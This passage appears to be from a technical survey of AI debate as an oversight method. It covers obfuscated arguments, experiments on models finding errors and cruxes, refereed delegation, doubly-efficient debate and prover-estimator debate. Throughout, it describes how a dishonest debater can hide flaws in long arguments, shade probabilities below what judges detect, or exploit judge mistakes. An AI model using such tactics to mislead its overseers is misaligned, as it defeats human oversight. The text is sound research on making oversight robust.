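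The honest arguments drawn up for comparison were also long and fragile. They had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and the largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A debater who gives each of 30 independent steps a 96 per cent chance of being right gives the whole chain only a 29 per cent chance. A dishonest challenger can therefore reject an honest argument while barely disagreeing with any part of it, and an honest challenger has to do the same with an obfuscated one.

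The judge must then rule on these tiny disagreements. If the honest debater gives a true claim a probability of 99.9 per cent, the dishonest one gives it 96 per cent, and both are scored with a logarithmic rule, the honest answer has the better expected score only if the judge is more than about 98.9 per cent sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano say their judges would often have needed at least 99 per cent confidence to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

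Another honest argument, about three icebergs, already had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. The people who wrote it expected the honest side to lose if one particular node went to the judge, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

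These trees are good evidence that people who know the physics can write such arguments, but weaker evidence that an equally good physicist can't find the flaw. A reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to test this, and Barnes replied that they hadn't done so systematically. She added that people may not be naturally good at this tactic even if AI systems could use it, so human experiments might understate the problem. The team also saw the tactic in free-text debates, but the dishonest side had so many other ways to cause confusion there that it was hard to tell how much this one contributed.

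### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

The same reader suggested that if the dishonest debater has built an argument of this kind, the honest debater should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted whether the honest debater could explain the suspicion. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will be clean. That feeling may be reliable, but it comes from experience, and the physicist may have no chain of reasons that a layperson could check. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even when every expert finds it suspicious, as long as nobody can show the judge why.

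Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would identify obfuscated arguments. One candidate was that the argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but honest experts also rely on shortcuts and instincts that they have to replace with longer explanations for a layperson. Another was that the argument is long and needs every step to hold, which is also true of many honest arguments. Banning either feature would therefore rule out some honest arguments too. The remedy looks most promising in cases like factoring, where the honest debater can point to a well-known reason why the flaw would be hard to find.

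The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, obfuscated arguments mean that people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class contains the questions for which one party can give a judge a complete proof to check in polynomial time, with the help of some coin flips. Debate then loses its main attraction, which was that a judge could rely on an exponentially large argument without anyone having to write it out.

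They thought this would matter in practice. An expert is often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something but can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that makes a layperson equally confident. AI models may often be in this position if they answer questions using concepts that people don't share. A model could get the right answer immediately and still be unable to find the error in an argument built from steps that a person can follow. Later protocols try to avoid this problem by asking the challenger for probabilities instead of a flaw, or by having it choose the next subclaim by a weighted random draw.

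### Can current models find the deciding point?

Mathematical proofs most directly test whether models can locate an error as well as detect one. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read a written proof and either call it correct or name the first wrong step. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judging alone, gave exactly the right label for 72.3 per cent of 350 olympiad problems and 75.0 per cent of 200 university-level ones. Accuracy rose to 81.4 and 84.5 per cent when the system first split the proofs into finer steps and checked suspicious ones with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. These figures also count sound proofs correctly passed, so they don't show how often a model finds the flaw in a proof already known to contain one. The task also had no opponent trying to make the flaw hard to find.

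A model can also locate the flaw in the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early mistake may look plausible where it occurs and become visible only through its consequences. The first step that a checker rejects may therefore not be the original mistake, and a challenger who disputes that step could lose the debate. Suppose that one function in a program returns a wrong price and a later function adds up the bill. The total is wrong, but a challenger who disputes the addition will lose, because the later function correctly adds the numbers it receives.

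Two studies of forecasting examine more broadly whether models know what a conclusion depends on. Both use the word "crux" for a smaller question whose answer could change the answer to the main one. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked a model to name the cruxes of a forecast in advance. They also collected many separate forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find factual questions on which they disagreed. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model named in advance the crux of whether free throws would be decisive, among others. But the forecasts differed over points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

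To measure the match, they pooled 25 cruxes of each kind, grouped the ones about the same question, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They then shuffled the cruxes' labels and counted again. Across 59 college basketball games, 13.4 per cent of groups contained both kinds, against 39.2 per cent after shuffling. Across 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent.

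A score below the shuffled figure means that the two lists were about different things, not that the model would have done better by naming cruxes at random. Two samples from a single list would have scored close to the shuffled figure. Some of the difference was due to vague cruxes. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes in the basketball study, the gap fell from 24.7 to 16.4 points, although the overlap hardly changed.

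*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested cruxes against prediction markets, where the price of a bet on a real event serves as its probability. Eight models each proposed one crux for each of 293 questions, and were scored on how far the market moved around the time the crux was settled. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment in hindsight. Starting from even odds, a move to 55 per cent is worth about 0.007 bits, a little over 57 per cent about 0.016, and 71 per cent about 0.13.

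Only Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Matching the hindsight score is unrealistic because it includes surprises that nobody could have foreseen, and prices also move for reasons unrelated to the crux. Still, small differences between cruxes greatly affected their scores. For the question of whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they made arrests. Another model's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, and that crux scored 0.002 bits.

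Forecasting is only indirect evidence about debate. Finding a forecast's crux differs from finding an error, because a forecast can depend on a fact that nobody has got wrong. A challenger also has the claimant's argument and a short list of subclaims, while these models had to think of the questions themselves. Seeing a finished argument seems to help. When Reber and colleagues took the cruxes from one completed basketball forecast, the gap was much smaller, with an overlap of 18.8 per cent against 25.1 per cent when shuffled. Most of their forecasts came from small models, and their measure gave a trivial crux as much weight as a decisive one. Their results are a reason to doubt that a model automatically knows what its own conclusions depend on, but they don't show how often a challenger would choose the wrong subclaim.

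### When a critic helps

The results are more encouraging when a model has a specific answer to criticise. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answered a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its answer without a critic. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 60.8 per cent of answers were right, a judge who approved everything would be 60.8 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

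Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it didn't help, it was only about as good as the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. The models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage wasn't enough by itself.

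The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always checked something themselves. In one of the failures, where gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, the share who did so fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the weak critics and passive judges occurred together, so the experiment can't show which caused the failures.

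*When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems, and debate then helped in five of eight pairings. For the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspected that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it, though cases that fool a critic are probably harder for a judge too.

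A reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent, and that macro-F1 might make debate look better than it was. The researchers accepted the first point. In response to the second, they reported that plain accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, in the three pairings that had succeeded on code and logic.

None of this required the critic to search a tree of subclaims. A critic can offer an input on which a program fails, and the judge can reject the program without anyone finding the faulty line. In the factoring debate, this would be like letting the challenger show the judge the primality test and stop there. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to its protocol.

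*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs the critic to find the one error that changes the outcome and explain it clearly to the judge if the answer is wrong, or to say that it is right if it is. The instructions don't cover a critic who knows that the answer is wrong but can't find the error.

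## Doubly-efficient debate: write out every step first, then let the challenger choose

In the factoring debate, the challenger knew that the conclusion was wrong but had no correct working to compare with the claimant's. By contrast, if two computers run the same program and report different results, their records of the run must diverge somewhere, and a third party can find where by comparing the records.

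### Two servers and a referee

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses this idea in a cloud computing protocol called refereed delegation of computation. A customer with a weak machine hires several servers to run a program. The protocol guarantees the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote could fail if most of them lied.

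Suppose two servers run the same 1,024-step program. Both start in the same state (the contents of memory and the current place in the program) but report different final states. The customer's machine, acting as referee, requests each server's state after step 512. If the two states match, the referee keeps the second half of the run, and if they differ, it keeps the first. Either way, the reported states match at the start of the remaining half and differ at the end, so the referee can halve it again.

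Suppose the servers' records match up to step 699 and differ from step 700 onwards. The referee asks about steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, in that order. After ten rounds, only step 700 is left. The referee carries out that step itself and sees which server was right. A program of about a million steps would take twenty rounds. Because whole states may be large, the servers instead send short fingerprints of them, made with a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

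Neither server chooses the step in dispute. The dishonest server has some influence over it, because it decides where to depart from the true record, but it can't lead the referee to a step where it is right. Wherever the search ends, the servers agree on the state before the step and the honest server has the correct state after it, so the dishonest server must be wrong about that step.

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, ran it on commercial cloud servers and found it practical. *Refereed Learning* (2025) adapts the arrangement to assessing AI models. It has two powerful provers compete to inform a learner and assumes that one of them is honest.

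Blockchains use the same kind of search to settle disputes. Arbitrum processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. If validators, the computers that vouch for these results, make conflicting claims, they repeatedly split the claims to narrow the dispute to a single step, which Ethereum can check (Arbitrum, *How BoLD bisection works*). The program is deterministic, so only one history is correct. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, anyone who knows the correct state has 6.4 days to challenge a false claim and can always win. BoLD went live on two Arbitrum chains in February 2025 (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025).

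Even in Arbitrum's disputes over program execution, recording every step in advance would take too much work. The Arbitrum Foundation explains that the parties first commit only to the state after each block of transactions, then fill in the states within a block once the dispute has narrowed to it. This delay is safe because the program and the state at the start of the block determine all the states within it. A debater who fills in the details of an ordinary argument later has far more freedom to choose them.

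### Halving a debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this idea to AI debate in their 2023 paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must also be more likely to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict those answers from their training, so people only have to answer the judge's questions.

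In the simplest version, only the claimant supplies states. For a calculation of 1,024 steps, the claimant gives the state after step 512 and the challenger says which half contains the error. The claimant then gives the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, two neighbouring states remain, and the judge checks whether the second follows from the first.

Here an honest challenger can run the whole calculation, whereas in the prime-counting game, which used the same halving, the count could be far too long for the challenger to repeat. If the claimant's middle state differs from the challenger's, the challenger picks the first half, and otherwise it picks the second. Even rerunning the disputed stretch in every round takes only 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 steps.

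A dishonest challenger can also choose, but gains nothing from it. An honest claimant takes the states from a correct run, so both halves are true in every round and the last step is valid. If the judge never errs, the protocol can therefore let the challenger choose every time, without flipping a coin or charging a fee.

The judge has to check that each middle state is well formed, which could be a lot of reading if the state includes a long draft contract. A second version avoids this. The claimant writes out the whole calculation, then the challenger picks one line it says is wrong and identifies the earlier lines that line depends on. The judge reads only those lines. The debate has a single round, and the claimant writes every line before learning which one the challenger will dispute, so it can't adapt the rest of the argument to that choice.

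The judge checks only whether the disputed line follows from the lines it depends on, so the challenger has to avoid lines that are wrong only because an earlier line is wrong. An example is the total in the program that returned a wrong price and then correctly added up the bill. An honest challenger can go through the claimant's record in order and dispute the first line that differs from its own record. All the earlier lines are correct, so the disputed line does not follow from them.

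### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a passage is acceptable, so in the full protocol the claimant gives the probability that a person would say yes to each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and the claimant gives a 75 per cent chance that a reader would find such a flaw in one study.

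The review can't continue without a yes or no, so the debaters draw one at random. Separate copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the answer is yes if the result is no more than 0.75. For example, 0.62 and 0.51 give 0.13, so the answer is yes and the study counts as flawed. One truly random number is enough to make the result random, so a dishonest debater can't bias borderline judgements in its favour.

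The challenger may stop the debate after any step. The judge then puts that step to human raters. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent, the claimant wins the whole debate. Otherwise the challenger wins. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last line of the review decides it.

A challenger who stops at an accurate step will almost certainly lose. But a dishonest claimant can still misstate many probabilities by amounts too small for the raters to detect. To limit the effect, the theorem assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The protocol sets its tolerance so that the undetected misstatements together change the probability of the conclusion by less than 1/150.

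K depends on the argument's structure. If a conclusion needs a yes to all of 1,000 questions, and each yes is certain, lowering each probability by a thousandth of a percentage point lowers the conclusion's probability by almost one point, so K is about 1,000. A majority vote over many independent questions is much less sensitive. If each question has a two-thirds chance of a yes, the probabilities have to fall by about a sixth, to one half, before the majority changes to no, so K is only about 6 however many questions there are.

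The number of human ratings grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, the square root is about 32, so the protocol saves no effort on the argument that needs every answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of ratings constant when K is fixed, because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But with K = 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, because it has to distinguish a stated 75 per cent from a true 75.2. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 260,000 people for a margin of error that small. A practical version could use looser settings, but it would let more shading through.

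The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. That is less than the 90 per cent the OpenAI team wanted from its human debates, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly different version in Lean, but ran no experiments with language models.

### The cost of writing everything out

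The honest debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. In the earlier example, recursion cut the number of written steps from a million to 2,000. Doubly-efficient debate needs all million, so it saves work for the judge but not for the claimant.

In return, the claimant can't hide a flaw in a part of the argument that nobody has written out. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the 2023 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by removing recursion entirely. Writing out every step makes sense for a contract, which someone has to write in full anyway. It may be impossible for a model that recognises a disease from patterns it learned across millions of scans, because a justification that people could check might have to go through the scans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that powerful systems may perform feasible computations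 for which any record people could check would be too long to produce.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and it leaves open what happens when people get some questions wrong. Writing out the whole argument first could help a dishonest challenger find such a question. If people wrongly reject one line in 100,000, a million-line argument contains about ten such lines.

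Checking individual lines also leaves the claimant some control over how the judge interprets them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when every report is accurate and the verdict is right, a debate can still give a strategically chosen interpretation of the evidence. In the caffeine review, a claimant could describe each study correctly but present the favourable ones more vividly.

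### Why ordinary arguments have no first difference

Comparing records works when both parties follow the same program, because line 700 of one record then corresponds to line 700 of the other. But one physicist explaining why the water level stays the same when the ice cube melts might start from Archimedes' principle, and another from the forces on the ice. Their third sentences would probably differ even if both explanations were correct, so a difference wouldn't show that either had made a mistake.

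The order of the lines is also partly arbitrary, so if the debaters dispute both the density of the ice and the weight of the air, either disagreement could come first. They can also write identical lines and still disagree, if they mean different things by a word such as "iceberg".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving both debaters the same plan. In the caffeine review, the plan is to search the literature, apply certain quality criteria and then run a specified statistical analysis. Two careful researchers could still search the same literature and produce different lists of studies.

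If there is no plan, the claimant can write one and justify each step. Both debaters then follow a very general program of checking that every step of the plan is clearly correct and then carrying it out. The challenger has no argument of its own to compare with the claimant's line by line, so it has to find a line that people would reject on its merits. For this to work, the claimant must also write out its inferences as lines, because an argument like the misleading one about the ice cube can go wrong even when all its claims are true. The theorem covers only arguments that people could have judged correctly by reading them in full.

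### One claimant and a random check

Cryptographers already had methods that let a weak computer check a long calculation done by a single powerful one. The most general of these need a precise mathematical description of every part of the calculation, so they fail when some answers come from a black box such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing debaters to get round this limit.

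In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. Their protocols have a single claimant and no challenger. These protocols can't cover every case, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-claimant method works for all computations that consult a black box. If the conclusion depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict either the argument or the source of the answers.

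Their first restriction is that the argument must be robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the answers never changes the conclusion. The claimant lists every question and answer the argument needs and commits to the list with a hash tree. This condenses the list into one fingerprint and lets the claimant later reveal any entry and prove that it hasn't changed. The claimant also gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the conclusion. After both steps, the judge draws 2/ε entries at random and compares them with the real answers.

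If ε is 1 per cent, the judge checks 200 answers, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. When more than 1 per cent of the answers are false, the chance of missing them all is at most

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

With 600 checks it falls to about 0.2 per cent. The claimant still decides where to put false answers, but must decide before the judge draws the sample. This guarantee holds only against claimants without the computing power to break the cryptography. Another version holds against claimants with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds, and also more checks when some questions depend on earlier answers.

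Few ordinary arguments are robust in this sense, and even a majority vote isn't if it might be close. When earlier answers determine later questions, one false answer may change the questions that follow, but it still counts as a single change, and the conclusion must hold despite it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That would protect against scattered human errors but do little against a claimant who concentrates its lies. If a conclusion depends on correct answers to all of 1,000 questions, the claimant only has to falsify just over half of the answers to one question. That is about one in 2,000 of all the answers, so the judge would need some 4,000 checks, four times the number of original questions.

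The second restriction is that the source of the answers must behave like a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree at no more than D points. The claimant commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge then picks a random point from an enormous range, asks the claimant for both polynomials' values there, and asks the source a single question. Even one false answer in a million would make the claimant's answer differ from the source's at almost every point, so this check would almost certainly expose it, and the argument itself doesn't have to be robust.

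A standard method extends a database into such a polynomial, so this protocol might suit claims about a large body of data. It is harder to apply to human judgement, because the random point will usually not correspond to any question one could ask a person.

Chen and colleagues haven't tested either protocol in practice, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough. The judge also needs a description of the computation the claimant is supposed to carry out, so the protocols don't yet cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

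## Prover-estimator debate: the claimant chooses after the challenger states probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate protects the honest side by making the claimant write out the whole argument, which loses the efficiency recursion was supposed to bring. Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the claimant chooses the next one to debate by looking for a probability that is wrong. A challenger that knows an argument is faulty, but not where, can express this in its probabilities.

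Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. They call the claimant the prover and the challenger the estimator.

### A debate as a series of bets

In the corrected version, the claimant first answers the main question yes or no, and the challenger states the probability that the right answer is yes. The claimant says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims. The challenger then gives probabilities for the subclaims.

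The challenger's new probabilities may contradict its old one. Suppose it first gave the main claim a 30 per cent chance, and now rates the subclaims so highly that together they imply 80 per cent. On average, the claimant wins half of that round's stake from the challenger if it said 30 was too low, and loses half if it said 30 was too high. The protocol settles the bet by drawing random answers to the subclaims from the challenger's probabilities and combining them into an answer to the main claim.

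The claimant now picks one subclaim, and the next bet is about the challenger's probability for it. In the last round, the judge's answer to the leaf question settles the bet. If the challenger gave the leaf a 70 per cent chance and the judge says yes, a claimant who said "too low" gains 30 per cent of the stake. A copy of the claimant that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the leaf, so the claimant can't adapt its evidence to the path the debate took. The saved copies in the OpenAI rules served a similar purpose.

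The claimant therefore both divides the argument into subclaims and chooses which one to debate. Under the older scoring, this would let a dishonest claimant win by picking a true subclaim and defending it. In prover-estimator debate, picking a true subclaim earns the claimant nothing if the challenger has already rated it as true.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the factoring debate, both debaters know that the claimant's number isn't prime, but neither knows where its factor lies. Suppose the claimant divides the range into ten intervals in each of six rounds.

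In prover-estimator debate, the challenger gives the main claim no chance of being true and gives each interval a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The claimant has to pick an interval and say which way the 90 per cent is wrong. If the judge could rule on the interval immediately, a claimant who said "too low" would be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 of the stake each time. The tenth time, it would lose 0.9. On average it gains

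0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so they also average zero. With q intervals, the challenger gives each a 1/q chance of being the false one, and the gains and losses still sum to zero.

Continuing the debate doesn't help the claimant. The interval it picked has a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor, so the challenger gives each of the ten smaller intervals inside it a 1 per cent chance. After six rounds, the claimant is betting on a single number that has a one-in-a-million chance of being the factor. It can argue that the challenger should have given this number a probability of zero, and it will almost always be right, but it can win only a millionth of the stake.

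The challenger also has to state how its probabilities depend on one another. If it treated the ten intervals as independent, the chance that all of them were free of factors would be 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, which contradicts the zero it gave the main claim. The claimant could then say that zero was too low and collect about a third of the stake without knowing anything about the factor. To prevent this, the protocol lets the challenger give a probability to every combination of answers. The challenger can then say that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, which agrees with the zero.

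### A claimant with a secret

A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if the claimant knows where the flaw is and the challenger doesn't. A claimant who made the number by multiplying two primes knows which interval contains the factor. It can pick that interval every time, say that the challenger's probability is too high, and arrive at a number that the challenger thinks is almost certainly not a factor. The judge divides and finds that it is a factor, so the claimant receives nearly the whole final stake for showing that its own claim was a lie.

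Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. He suggested letting the challenger see the claimant's reasoning or context, because the challenger has to know what the claimant knows. If the claimant is a much stronger model, he expects it to find arguments that the challenger can't defend against.

### Robust arguments and rising stakes

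The protocol must also protect an honest claimant from a challenger who lies about the probabilities. A dishonest challenger could assign a true claim a probability of zero, then distribute the error across the subclaims so that each probability looks almost right. Whether this works depends on how much small errors in the subclaims can change the verdict on the main claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number ρ.

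Suppose that for every subclaim, the challenger gives the wrong answer a probability of at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, however the challenger links its doubts about different subclaims,

probability of the wrong answer to the main claim ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ means the argument is robust. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate doubts of 10 per cent each can add up to certainty that the claim is false. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are in favour, ρ is about 4.

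When ρ is 4, a challenger can hide a complete lie about the main claim behind errors of 25 percentage points in the subclaims, then hide one of those errors behind errors of about 6 points in the next round, and so on. If the stakes were equal in every round, the penalty for the lie would be almost nothing by the time the judge exposed it. The protocol therefore multiplies the stake by ρ each round.

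In an argument with a ρ of 4 and three rounds of division, the claimant first receives one point if a random draw from the challenger's first probability agrees with its answer. Three bets follow, with stakes of 4, 16 and 64 points, and the judge's ruling decides a last bet of 256. Suppose the claim is true and the challenger gives it a probability of zero, so the honest claimant doesn't get the first point. The claimant knows the right answers, so it always picks the subclaim with the largest error and says the probability is too low. The table shows the challenger's error at each bet if it has hidden the lie as well as it can until then, and what it loses if the truth comes out at that point.

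| Bet | Stake in points | Challenger's error on the claim at issue | Points lost if the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Second round | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Third round | 64 | 6.25% | 4 |
| Judge's ruling | 256 | about 1.6% | 4 |

The challenger can delay the loss but can't reduce it, and it loses four points to save one. If the stake were one point throughout, the challenger would lose only 1/64 of a point from the judge's ruling, so the lie would leave it better off.

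The rising stakes also make the protocol sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose the claimant finds a true leaf that the judge will wrongly reject. The challenger correctly gives it a 98 per cent chance, the claimant says "too high", and the judge's mistake earns the claimant about 251 points. An honest claimant facing an honest challenger earns one point per debate. A claimant who found such a leaf in one debate in 250 would therefore earn as much from the judge's mistakes as it would by answering every question honestly.

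The challenger could protect itself by predicting the judge's answer instead of the right one. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving, argued that this fails if the judge's answers are inconsistent. The claimant can then lead the debate to a point where the challenger must contradict either the judge or its own earlier probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic bias in the judge is a serious problem. The theorem avoids it by assuming the judge's answers are correct.

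### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers arguments of depth d and counts the judge's last bet as a stake of 1. If an honest claimant can divide the question in a ρ-stable way and knows the answers to all the subclaims, its average reward against any challenger, even one with unlimited computing power, is at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

This is called completeness: a claimant with a suitable true argument can win. Soundness limits what a dishonest claimant can earn. For any claimant, there is a challenger who keeps its average reward below

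(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the challenger can shrink by computing more. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be robust, so a claimant can't escape the limit by offering a delicate one.

In the three-round example, an honest claimant averages at least 1/256, or 0.0039. A claimant who lies on a tenth of the questions averages at most 0.0035 plus η. For the honest claimant to average more, η has to be below about 0.0004.

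In principle, the claimant's average reward therefore shows whether training has worked. A reward below 1/ρ^(d+1) means the claimant is answering some questions wrongly or has no suitable argument for some of them. A higher reward is reassuring only if the challenger is playing well, because the claimant can also earn points when the challenger states careless probabilities.

### Probabilities that the claimant can't fault

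In the factoring example, the right probabilities were easy to see. For other arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a challenger can find probabilities that the claimant can't distinguish from the truth. The challenger needn't know which subclaims are true, because its probabilities only have to pass every test the claimant can run. They pass a test if, on average over many questions, it gives almost the same result for the true answers as for random answers drawn from the probabilities.

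The proof starts with arbitrary probabilities. If the claimant has a test that distinguishes them from the truth, such as a way of picking subclaims that the challenger has rated too low, the proof shifts the probabilities slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until no test shows a difference larger than a chosen limit, δ. The method is online gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, and it takes at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims and a δ of 0.01, that is about 92 million corrections.

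Nobody could build the challenger this way, because each correction requires the true answers, which may take an exponential amount of computation to work out. The proof shows that a fairly small program with the corrections already built in exists, but not that training a model will find it.

"Fairly small" also has to be read with care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest debater's effort as comparable to the opponent's, but the size of the program grows in proportion to

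q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question, and the program may consult the claimant at every step. Each additional subclaim multiplies the size by at least eight, because the challenger has to weigh every combination of true and false answers. With ten subclaims, three rounds and an η of 0.0004, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 for each bit of the question, before any constant factors. With 99 subclaims, as in the example of the scientific literature, 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89. These are upper limits, and a trained model might find good probabilities far more cheaply. But the theorem gives a useful limit only when each round has few subclaims.

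Having fewer subclaims per round makes the tree deeper. With ten subclaims per round, six rounds and a ρ of 4, the honest reward is 1/16,384 of the final stake. This is small, but far better than a blind guesser's one in a million.

### Right on average, against a fixed claimant

The guarantee holds on average over many questions. The challenger's probabilities can be badly wrong for one program, as long as the claimant can't find a pattern in such errors. The outcome of a single debate also depends on random draws, so the protocol is better suited to training than to deciding one important question. In training, occasional wrong verdicts matter little if honest answers receive more reward overall.

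The order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. The proof first fixes the claimant's strategy and then builds a challenger to match it, partly by running copies of the claimant, so if the claimant's strategy changes, the challenger may have to change too. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here the claimant) commits to a strategy knowing that a follower will make the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions, the claimant answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. For training, they recommend updating the challenger several times for each update to the claimant, so that the claimant always learns from debates against a well-prepared opponent.

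Li and colleagues consider both features weaknesses. Their later protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is the best strategy in it whatever the opponent does.

### The mistake in the 2025 version

The 2025 definition of stability measured the wrong kind of error because it used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given how the earlier ones turned out. Suppose all ten subclaims of an argument are true, but a dishonest challenger says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. The challenger then gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, which is off by only ten points. But its conditional probability for the tenth subclaim, given that the first nine are true, is zero, which is off by 100 points.

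The old definition covered only challengers whose conditional errors were all small, so it excluded this one. An argument could count as stable even though a challenger could overturn it by linking its doubts in this way. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows any links between the doubts. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors for the new version, found and fixed the error.

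The correction also means that errors in a robust argument no longer have to shrink on the way up from the subclaims to the main claim. In their 2025 summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving described an argument in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim gives, say, 95 per cent confidence in the main claim, as when many independent witnesses agree. But a challenger can say that there is a 10 per cent chance that all the witnesses are wrong together, and then confidence in the main claim is only 90 per cent. Under the corrected definition, ρ is therefore at least 1 for any claim that false subclaims could overturn, and the rising stakes make up for the growth in errors.

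### Delicate arguments lose

A correct argument can depend on too many subclaims for the protocol to work. Suppose the stakes rise fourfold each round, but the honest claimant's argument needs all ten subclaims to be true in each of six rounds. A dishonest challenger assigns the true main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false. Each round, it can make its error ten times smaller, while the stakes grow only fourfold. When the judge rules, the challenger loses about 0.016 points for the lie, which has already saved it one point.

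The challenger's probabilities here match those an honest challenger gives against an obfuscated argument. Nobody in the debate can tell the two cases apart, so the protocol has to treat them alike, and it rejects both. Raising the stakes tenfold each round would protect the honest claimant, but the claimant's reward would fall to one ten-millionth of the final stake. The training signal would then be no better than if the debate searched the leaves at random.

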